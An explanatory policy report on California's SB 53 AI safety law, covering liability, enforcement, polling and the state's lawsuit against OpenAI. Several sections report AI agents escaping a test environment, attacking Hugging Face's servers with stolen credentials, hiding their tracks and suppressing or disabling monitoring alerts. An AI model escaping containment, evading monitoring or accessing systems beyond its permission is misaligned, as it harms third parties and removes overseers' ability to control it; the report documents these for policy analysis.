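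By 1 December Newsom was talking about a longer timetable. At an event in San Francisco he said that four lawmakers, whom he didn't name, had drafted bills based on the report, and that he believed new laws could pass in the next few months. He still preferred a special session because the legislation could take effect immediately. CalMatters thought Becerra was more likely to call one, if he decided it was necessary.

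Newsom also announced that he would issue another executive order the following week to let agencies begin administrative work on the new rules before the legislature had passed them. When asked whether he was trying to influence the incoming administration, he replied that he was doing his job and that there was "no time to waste". Under such an order, agencies could plan a licensing system or draft standards, but they could not make a developer submit to a test or obey a shutdown order until the legislature gave them that power. They might also have to redo some of the work if the legislature changed the bills.

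## Did SB 53 settle who pays when a frontier model causes harm?

SB 53 left the question of who pays to other laws. It penalises large developers that break its rules, but gives people and businesses harmed by a model no legal claim. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) described this when the bill was signed as trading away liability provisions. Victims have to rely on negligence, product liability, public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, which all predate frontier AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on the last two when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

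### What victims can use instead

| Legal route | Who can sue | Main difficulty | What a court can award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone harmed | Proving carelessness; purely financial losses rarely count | Damages |
| Strict product liability | Anyone injured by a defective product | The model must be a product that the company has put on the market | Damages |
| Public nuisance | Public officials; private people who suffered a special injury | Showing serious and unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares | Orders to end the nuisance; damages for private plaintiffs |
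| Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | Showing an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Orders and repayment; civil penalties for prosecutors only |
| SB 53 | Attorney general; covered employees, over retaliation | Showing a breach of the law's own duties | Up to $1 million per violation; nothing for victims of the model |

Negligence is the most obvious claim after an AI cyberattack. If AI agents wipe a hospital's servers, the hospital can argue that the developer tested the agents carelessly and should pay for the repairs. A shop that lost a week's sales because the attack took down its web host would have a harder case. In 2019, the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak recover lost income, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property.

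Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove a defect but not carelessness. It fits released chatbots better than experimental models, although courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private plaintiff is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence and unfair competition. Hugging Face would struggle to bring product claims like these, because the agents attacked it during OpenAI's testing and one of the models behind them was unreleased.

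SB 53 may still help some victims indirectly. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. A developer that ignored its published framework could therefore be presumed negligent. The presumption would not apply if a judge decided that SB 53 exists to inform the public and the state.

Under SB 1047, the hospital in the example would still have had to claim negligence, but its lawyers could have cited a statute that required careful testing. SB 53 only requires the developer to describe its approach and follow it.

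### AB 316 and the defence that the AI acted alone

AB 316, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, bars one defence that developers might have raised against all these claims. A company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53, and both laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

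Under AB 316, a victim must still prove every part of the claim before the company is liable, and the company may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, OpenAI could defend itself against a victim's claim by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its agents did, but not by arguing that the agents had acted on their own.

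Foreseeability is therefore likely to matter a great deal in lawsuits over escaped agents, and SB 53 makes it easier to prove. A large developer has to publish how it assesses catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model escapes its control. After naming that danger publicly, the developer will find it harder to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable. This supports the base view, because the disclosures can be used in liability cases even though SB 53 has no liability rule. That possibility also gives developers a reason to write vaguer reports.

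### Enforcement since January 2026

No SB 53 penalty appears to have been announced by the start of December 2026. The number of incident reports isn't public, because the reports are confidential and the first official summary isn't due until January 2027. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the new AI laws.

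The best-known accusation came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cyberattacks under its own safety framework. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving or working against its developer, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and did not think it could.

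OpenAI said it believed it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute shows a weakness in letting developers write the rules that bind them. A company can defend whichever reading of an ambiguous framework suits it, then rewrite the passage as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". But because SB 53 had made the framework binding, his group could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, when a year earlier it could have alleged only a broken voluntary promise.

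### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener considered this a mistake. The attack fairly clearly falls outside three of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control both count only if they cause death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt. An autonomous cyberattack like this one can also amount to a catastrophic risk, but nothing reported suggests harm on the scale the law requires.

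The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It doesn't require injury or damage, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack arguably met this definition. The agents got out of an environment OpenAI built to contain them, and TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*, a Turkish report drawing on the BBC, says they tried to hide their tracks. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, but a test of hacking skill isn't necessarily designed to get agents to deceive their developer. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on a real company would also be good evidence that the danger had grown.

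The difficulty is the word "deceptive," because an agent that finds a hole in its container can escape without deceiving anyone. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Those methods may have deceived Hugging Face, but SB 53's definition requires that the model deceived OpenAI. The definition also would not cover the agents hiding their tracks if they hid them only from Hugging Face.

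A later discovery fits the definition better. According to the state's lawsuit, as quoted by the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This would meet the definition if the agents actually did so by deceiving the company, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

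It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Office of Emergency Services. The company announced the attack on 21 July, so if it was reportable, the 15-day deadline passed on 5 August at the latest. A public announcement would not have replaced the report.

OpenAI and Newsom both later acted as if the definition was too narrow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported the company's request on 24 August, and in his September order Newsom asked officials to consider adding loss of control to the definition. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours, because that bill counted autonomous attacks and serious failures of controls as safety incidents if they increased the risk of critical harm.

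### The state's case against OpenAI

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September. By 2 October he had served a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In it, he said developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models did not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. Six weeks later he sued in San Francisco Superior Court. TRT Haber described the suit as the first of its kind by an American state.

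The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties whom the state may name later. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring. It also alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with models, although it had assured the public that these experiments were strictly controlled.

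According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. In the weeks before it, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The complaint also describes attacks on databases of widely used software code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports further allegations that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

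OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. If SB 53 had required developers to report every loss of control, the state could have learned of these cases as they happened.

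The state argues under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also argues under public nuisance law that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs any social value the testing has.

The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. Nuisance claims traditionally concern harms that affect many people at once, such as pollution or a blocked road, while the attack at the centre of this case hit one company. The long list of other incidents helps the state by making the danger look general and continuing. The misleading-statement part of the unfair competition claim is more conventional, since the state can compare what OpenAI said about its test environments with what happened in them.

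In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which may anticipate OpenAI's best defence. OpenAI could argue that a company can't be expected to foresee something that has never happened before, and AB 316 leaves that defence open in claims over harm caused by AI. OpenAI had described the attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident", the Associated Press reported, but the state says the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

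### Penalties, orders and OpenAI's reply

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting roughly 240,000 misleading communications about its pelvic mesh products at $1,250 each. The penalty could therefore depend more on how many people saw OpenAI's safety assurances than on the number of escapes.

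The other remedies may matter more than the penalties. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported that the suit would require the company to add monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If a judge ordered this, OpenAI would have to meet a safety standard that it had not set for itself, something SB 53 never requires. The order would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could carry on as before unless the state sued them too or the legislature acted.

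None of this would necessarily compensate Hugging Face. Penalties go to the public treasury, and the repayment order covers money OpenAI gained, while a hacked company's losses are mostly the costs of repairs and investigation. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover those costs.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out his company for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

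Pusateri is right that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. TRT Haber reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed similar attacks by their models. This matters more to whether OpenAI was careless than to whether it misled the public about its own testing, which the other companies' disclosures wouldn't excuse. A court deciding whether a company was careless may compare its precautions with those of others in the industry. If every large developer's precautions failed, OpenAI can argue that it did no worse than the rest, and the state can reply that the whole industry was careless.

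California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has been transparent and answered the office's requests. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

### What the suit implies about SB 53

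The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a nuisance. It doesn't list SB 53, and reports on the suit by the Associated Press, CBS News and the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*) don't mention the law. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because a business practice that breaks another statute can count as unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

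One allegation in the complaint, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", could fall under SB 53. If any of those policies were in the framework that the company must publish, breaking them would violate SB 53 and could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A materially false public statement about catastrophic risk would also be a violation.

Bonta had a good reason to build the case on other laws, whether or not he thought OpenAI had broken SB 53. SB 53 lets him seek only a civil penalty, while the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law also let him ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, as SB 1047 would have.

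Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Besides the company's admission of more than 80 losses of control, the state cites its October report about agents disabling monitoring and a research report published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Accounts of the suit do not describe these as SB 53 filings. OpenAI gave the first figure to the attorney general's office, and it may have published the two reports voluntarily. The base view was that information from SB 53's disclosures would support stronger action, but in this case much of the information seems to have come from an investigation and other company statements.

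If SB 53 turns out to have supplied the unlawful practice or false statement at the centre of the case, the case will be a strong example for the base view, because the law would have made a company's safety promises enforceable in court with much broader remedies than SB 53 itself provides. If the case succeeds without SB 53, it will show that California could already act against a frontier developer under existing laws.

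Other states have already sued OpenAI under general law over different harms. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued over ChatGPT in June 2026, relying on unfair-practices law and public nuisance. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued on 14 October. These cases concern harm to chatbot users, including children, but they suggest that a state doesn't need a law like SB 53 to take a frontier developer to court.

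The suit counts against a broad version of the ceiling view, because SB 53 did not stop the attorney general from seeking stronger measures. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about new legislation, because an attorney general can sue without a vote in the legislature or the governor's signature. Bonta also had influence over OpenAI before SB 53 could have helped him. In October 2025, after investigating the company's restructuring plan, he announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

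Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the suit confirmed a danger his group had long warned about. He added that the safety practices of OpenAI and other frontier companies were not good enough to protect the public, TRT Haber reported. So at least one group behind SB 53 did not think the law had settled the matter.

### Liability bills since SB 53

California appears to have enacted no new liability rule for frontier developers between the signing of SB 53 and December 2026. The frontier proposals that got furthest dealt with audits and standards. Legislators may have introduced a liability bill that died early and attracted little attention.

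The most prominent proposal on liability, the original SB 813, would have protected developers whose models passed an outside assessment. McNerney later dropped that provision, leaving developers with no new protection and no new duty to pay. Newsom's November proposals also did not address who should pay for harm.

Newsom was willing to let people sue over other AI products. On 13 October 2025, the same day he signed AB 316, he signed SB 243, which lets people injured by a companion chatbot operator's violations sue for damages. A year later, SB 1119 gave harmed children and their parents a right to sue. Jenner & Block described a proposed 2026 ballot measure on children's AI that would have let people sue and would have revived stricter rules that had failed in the legislature or been vetoed.

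Chatbot cases usually involve an identifiable victim who used the product. A frontier model might harm thousands of people who never used it, and its developer might be unable to pay them all. A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, or make them pay for certain disasters whether or not they were careless. Neither idea is among the main proposals for 2027.

A testing mandate could still change who pays, even if it contained no liability provisions. Once the state sets a safety standard, a developer that falls short and causes harm will find it hard to persuade a court that it took reasonable care, while a developer that meets the standard will offer its test results as evidence of reasonable care.

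## Did public concern and advocacy campaigns fade after SB 53?

Polls show no sign that Californians lost interest in AI safety rules after Newsom signed SB 53. But no pollster seems to have asked them the same question about catastrophic risk before and after September 2025, so it is unclear whether that concern rose or fell. Worry about jobs and data centres is better documented, and it was an election issue by late 2026. It is clearer that campaigning continued, since by autumn 2026 at least two of SB 53's three sponsors wanted much stronger rules and a new campaign was asking for more than Newsom had proposed in November.

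### The disputed polls on SB 1047

Pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047 several times in the summer of 2024 and got contradictory answers. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants governments to act against catastrophic risks from AI, found in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) that 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. Respondents read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions, and then read arguments from both sides.

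A month later, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28 percent in favour of SB 1047 and 46 percent against. Rosenblatt is a partner at the polling firm Bold Decision, and his memo names no client. His respondents first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state within five years. In the next question, they read that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines under the bill if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules could drive companies and jobs out of California. They read no argument for the bill. The description was also misleading, since few small start-ups could afford the $100 million training runs that SB 1047 mainly covered.

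The institute then wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The question they agreed on listed the bill's main duties, including audits, and gave each side's arguments. Sixty-two percent of respondents supported the bill, according to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

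| Poll in 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support / oppose SB 1047 | Should California lead on AI rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% / 20% | 57% yes; 16% preferred to avoid harsh rules |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | Against only | 28% / 46% | 25% preferred state policies; 51% federal |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | Both sides, in agreed wording | 62% / 25% | 47% yes, if Congress stays inactive; 34% federal only |

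The August and September polls were both online surveys of about 1,000 likely voters, so the wording probably explains most of the 34-point gap in support. The joint poll is the most trustworthy of the three because a critic of the bill helped write it. Its results also show that Wiener was wrong when he later recalled that support approached 80 percent even in polling that both sides ran together.

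The AI Policy Institute was not a neutral pollster. Its *Poll*, a release about a survey of 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August, included a statement claiming an "undeniable public mandate" for SB 1047 without Anthropic's proposed changes.

Support for SB 1047 was broad but not very firm. In the July survey, 52 percent wanted Newsom to sign the bill and 47 percent wanted their legislators to vote for it, but about a third or more were unsure on each question. Nearly half of respondents said a state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. Newsom could reasonably have concluded from these results that a veto would do him little political harm.

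The July respondents also judged the bill's parts separately. Seventy percent wanted developers of large models to be liable for catastrophic harm, 67 percent wanted mandatory tests of whether the models could cause it, and 73 percent wanted an emergency shutdown capability. Majorities favoured the main provisions that SB 53 later left out. A smaller majority, 53 percent, wanted a new state division to oversee developers.

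### Before and after September 2025

The best evidence from just before SB 53 is the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), for which YouGov questioned 1,601 adults between 27 June and 24 July 2025, while the Assembly was considering the bill. Majorities put safety ahead of innovation. Respondents also thought the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and to provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. SB 53 required large developers to write the plan but did not require them to test to any outside standard. Repeating the question about testing would be a good way to find out whether the law satisfied the public, but no pollster seems to have done so.

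Other polls from before the signing asked broader questions. Jefferson Public Radio's *Just over half of Californians have negative views of AI* (2024) reported a December 2024 survey by the Public Policy Institute of California, a nonpartisan research organisation. TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025) found that 55 percent of 1,400 adults were more concerned than excited about future advances. In the same survey, 70 percent wanted strong laws to make sure AI is fair, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI*. A person can want fairness rules for hiring software without having a view on frontier models, so these figures are weak evidence about support for testing mandates.

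After SB 53, DHM Research's *DHM California Pulse Survey* (2026) asked 500 residents a related question in April 2026. Forty-two percent wanted California to lead in setting AI rules even if its rules differed from national standards, 38 percent preferred mostly national rules, and 20 percent were unsure. The closest earlier result is the 47 to 34 percent in the joint poll of September 2024, but the two results can't show a decline because the earlier poll asked only likely voters, its question specified that Congress was inactive, and the later survey had a margin of error of 4.4 points.

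DHM Research also asked what the most important problem facing California was. Cost of living came first with 32 percent, followed by housing and homelessness, and AI was not among the 25 or so answers the firm listed. Yet 84 percent of the same respondents supported making AI companies disclose their training data. Most Californians evidently supported AI rules when asked about them, but few considered AI the state's most important problem. Without a matching question from 2024, these results don't show that SB 53 made the issue less pressing.

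The Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) is one of the few Californian polls since SB 53 to ask about catastrophic risk. In May 2026, the campaign group worked with the firm Public Policy Polling to survey voters in the congressional district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican. A majority opposed what the group called his efforts to weaken protection against catastrophic AI risk. The result suggests that voters in a Republican-held district also support such rules, but the group was campaigning against Obernolte's AI policies, and the poll covered only one of California's 52 congressional districts.

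Jobs are the only topic on which a pollster repeated a question. The trend tables in PPIC's *Californians and Their Economic Well-Being* (2025) show that 33 percent of employed Californians were very or somewhat concerned in December 2024 that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. That figure had barely changed by late October 2025, a few weeks after the signing, when it was 32 percent, but the share who were not concerned at all had risen from 27 to 35 percent.

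PPIC also asked whether AI would reduce the number of jobs in respondents' own industry. In October 2025, about half of employed adults thought it would, and the share was highest among African Americans and Los Angeles residents (Baldassare, Bonner and colleagues, 2025). Emerson College asked 1,000 likely voters a similar question in February 2026, and 63 percent expected fewer jobs, according to The Dallas Express' *California Poll*.

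| Question to Californians | Before SB 53 | After SB 53 | Do the answers show a trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should government require safety tests of advanced AI? | Yes, in summer 2025 (Klaus and colleagues) | No repeat known | No |
| Should California lead on AI rules? | 47% yes, September 2024 (AI Policy Institute) | 42% yes, April 2026 (DHM Research) | No, the wording and samples differ |
| Are you concerned that AI will cost you your job or hours? | 33%, December 2024 (PPIC) | 32%, October 2025 (PPIC) | Yes: no real change, within weeks of the signing |
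| Will AI reduce jobs in your industry? | 52%, December 2024 (PPIC) | 49%, October 2025 (PPIC); 63%, February 2026 (The Dallas Express) | No, the samples differ |

### National opinion in 2026

No statewide poll on frontier safety rules seems to have followed the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents, so national polls are the nearest substitute. National support for mandates was already strong before the incidents, which may have made voters more anxious. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters nationwide wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach.

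CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a national survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others. Respondents generally wanted to slow development, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

In October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats thought the pace too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, so the figure for heavily Democratic California may well be higher. In TechEquity's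 2025 survey of Californians, almost half thought AI was advancing too quickly. The two results do not establish a rise, because they come from different pollsters and different populations.

California consulted its residents in 2026 through Engaged California, an online programme that any resident could join from May. Holding AI companies accountable for harm was one of the three themes with the strongest support, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a release based on material from the governor's office. Participants volunteered, so the results don't measure public opinion. They do make it more noticeable that Newsom's proposals on frontier AI a month later had no rule on who pays for harm.

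### Children, jobs and data centres

Much of the political activity around AI in 2026 had little to do with catastrophic risk. At the end of the legislative session, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal described a "heightened level of tech anxiety" that ran from social media to data centres to AI taking jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reigning In Big Tech*. Legislators could respond to all of these concerns without voting on frontier models. They passed bills to restrict addictive features for users under 16, require 60 days' notice of AI-related layoffs and give customers of large businesses access to a human representative.

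Opposition to data centres was especially broad. Emerson's February poll found that 47 percent of respondents opposed building them in or near their communities, while 24 percent were in favour. In July, PPIC found strong opposition across parties and regions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Californians back Becerra and reject AI data centers by big margins* (2026). Residents may object because of electricity bills or water supplies, whether or not they worry about AI escaping human control.

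The midterm campaign also mixed these subjects. *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026) cites an NBC poll in which 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question covered both, so the poll doesn't measure how many people were voting on AI safety. Walters also reported that Democrats spent more than $100 million on advertisements portraying Republicans as too accommodating to AI companies, and he linked the spending to fears about jobs and about data centres' use of water and power. Both figures are for the national campaign, not the California races, and the advertisements did not call for testing mandates.

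The number of AI bills is also a poor measure of concern about frontier risk. MultiState's 2025 count covered every state for a single year, and most of the bills dealt with other AI topics, so the count can't show whether California's interest changed after the signing.

### What the sponsors asked for next

Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, went further and called for minimum safety standards, which SB 53 does not set. CalMatters reported in September 2026 that Seve Christian, Encode's director of California policy, wanted the state to enforce such standards before companies release AI products, as governments do for aircraft and medicines.

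Christian's demand also went further than the order Newsom issued that week, although the governor's November report proposed state standards. The Secure AI Project, another sponsor, then called for the report's recommendations to become law immediately.

Advocates pushed less for frontier mandates in the first part of 2026. The sponsors did not advance a compulsory frontier audit bill in the legislature, and Encode worked on SB 813, which was by then a voluntary scheme. Some advocacy was defensive, such as the Tech Oversight Project's May campaign to stop Obernolte from weakening existing protections. The stronger demands on record came after the summer incidents. Advocates may have wanted mandates all along and waited for a better opportunity, or the incidents may have persuaded them to ask for more. It is unclear from their statements which is true, but the statements do show that these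 groups did not consider the work finished.

### Two ballot initiatives

California lets citizens propose laws directly to voters if they collect enough signatures. In December 2025, OpenAI released such an initiative on safety controls for companion chatbots. It would have raised trust and safety standards, particularly for minors, and required operators to report on their efforts, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A children's measure proposed that autumn would have gone further by letting people sue and reviving chatbot rules that Newsom had vetoed in October.

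OpenAI had opposed SB 53, so its initiative suggests that at the end of 2025 it was more willing to accept rules for chatbots than for frontier models. By writing its own proposal, the company could also influence how strict those rules would be. Voters could not have decided on the initiative until November 2026, and by then Newsom had signed SB 1119 with OpenAI's support.

A separate initiative, aimed more directly at powerful AI systems, would have created a California AI Safety Commission of seven appointed experts to regulate the companies that develop or control them. According to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), a company would have had to submit a safety plan covering harms such as job displacement and loss of human control, and notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities. SB 53 does not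 require such notice.

Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records that the initiative did not reach the November ballot. That is weak evidence about public opinion, because collecting signatures across California takes a lot of money and organisation. The initiative does show that somebody was asking for a frontier regulator within months of SB 53, well before the summer incidents.

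### The campaign for a special session

After Newsom released his report in November 2026, a new campaign urged him to call a special session of the legislature before leaving office. Its appeal to the governor, AI Special Session's *Newsom*, asks lawmakers to turn the report into law and immediately cap automated AI research. Supporters can make three short calls to officials and join a mailing list that sends requests for action in their districts.

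The campaign openly disagrees with the report about the cap. Newsom's advisers wanted the state to have the power to impose one once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe, but wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign replies that technology moves faster than government, and that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late to act. Its argument is strongest if AI research could speed up within weeks, because officials would then have little time to recognise the danger and respond. But an immediate cap would require the state to choose a limit before it had collected the disclosures meant to show how much automated research companies were doing.

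AI Special Session calls itself an independent grassroots campaign, but its home page doesn't list its organisers or its number of supporters, so it is hard to judge how much public pressure it represents. Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session in September, so the campaign can't take credit for the idea.

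## How much of what followed can be traced to SB 53?

SB 53 clearly shaped the frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois passed after it, and much of its wording reappears in a federal bill. Its effect on politics inside California is harder to establish. Federal hostility to state AI laws, the likelihood of another veto and the loss of the bill's author could all explain why no frontier mandate advanced in early 2026. The escaped agents and the companies' change of position explain most of the later turn towards mandates. Other states are a useful comparison because they dealt with the same companies and federal government but had not made California's 2025 bargain.

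### Rival explanations for the quiet months

On 11 December 2025, ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States also risked losing federal broadband money. The Institute for Law & AI expected the task force to argue that some state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules.

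The order named only Colorado's AI Act, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) said the California and New York laws could be prime targets. A legislator might well have hesitated to add duties to a law the administration could soon challenge in court, and supporters of SB 53 may have preferred to defend it as it stood. Wiener was doing so in February, when he called it "absurd" for the federal government to pass no rules of its own while telling the states not to either, Broadband Breakfast reported.

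However, the order didn't stop other states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI law eight days later, and the Illinois legislature passed a stricter one in May. California's own legislators later passed the two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, and made audits compulsory for companion chatbots. Fear of the federal government is therefore a weak explanation for California's lack of a frontier mandate.

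The expectation of another veto explains more. Newsom had rejected SB 1047, and SB 53 reached him only after legislators had removed its audit clause. Wiener predicted that audits might return under the next governor, which suggests that he saw little point in sending Newsom another audit bill. There is little direct evidence, since legislators rarely announce the bills they decide not to write. In September 2026 Newsom was willing to consider mandatory outside checks, but legislators had to choose their bills months earlier, when his record suggested he would oppose such checks. His resistance also predated SB 53, so this explanation would hold even if the law had changed nothing.

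Another explanation is that Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier bills, had no specific AI plans for 2026 and was running for Congress. This is harder to separate from SB 53, because passing the bill may have freed him to move on. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well, Wiener might have returned with a third bill, or he might have run for Congress anyway.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stronger bill than SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores got it through the legislature in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

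New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened to veto it unless legislators replaced the entire text with SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that her opening proposal was nearly identical to SB 53. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026. The rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

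The sponsors lost several of the bill's main provisions:

- The ban on unreasonably risky releases disappeared.
- The law now identifies large developers by revenue, not by what they spend on computing. The original test would have covered well-funded companies that earn little, and more Chinese developers.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

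An early version also required outside evaluation, but the signed law doesn't, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That requirement may have been dropped before SB 53 existed, so its removal is weaker evidence of California's influence than Hochul's rewrite.

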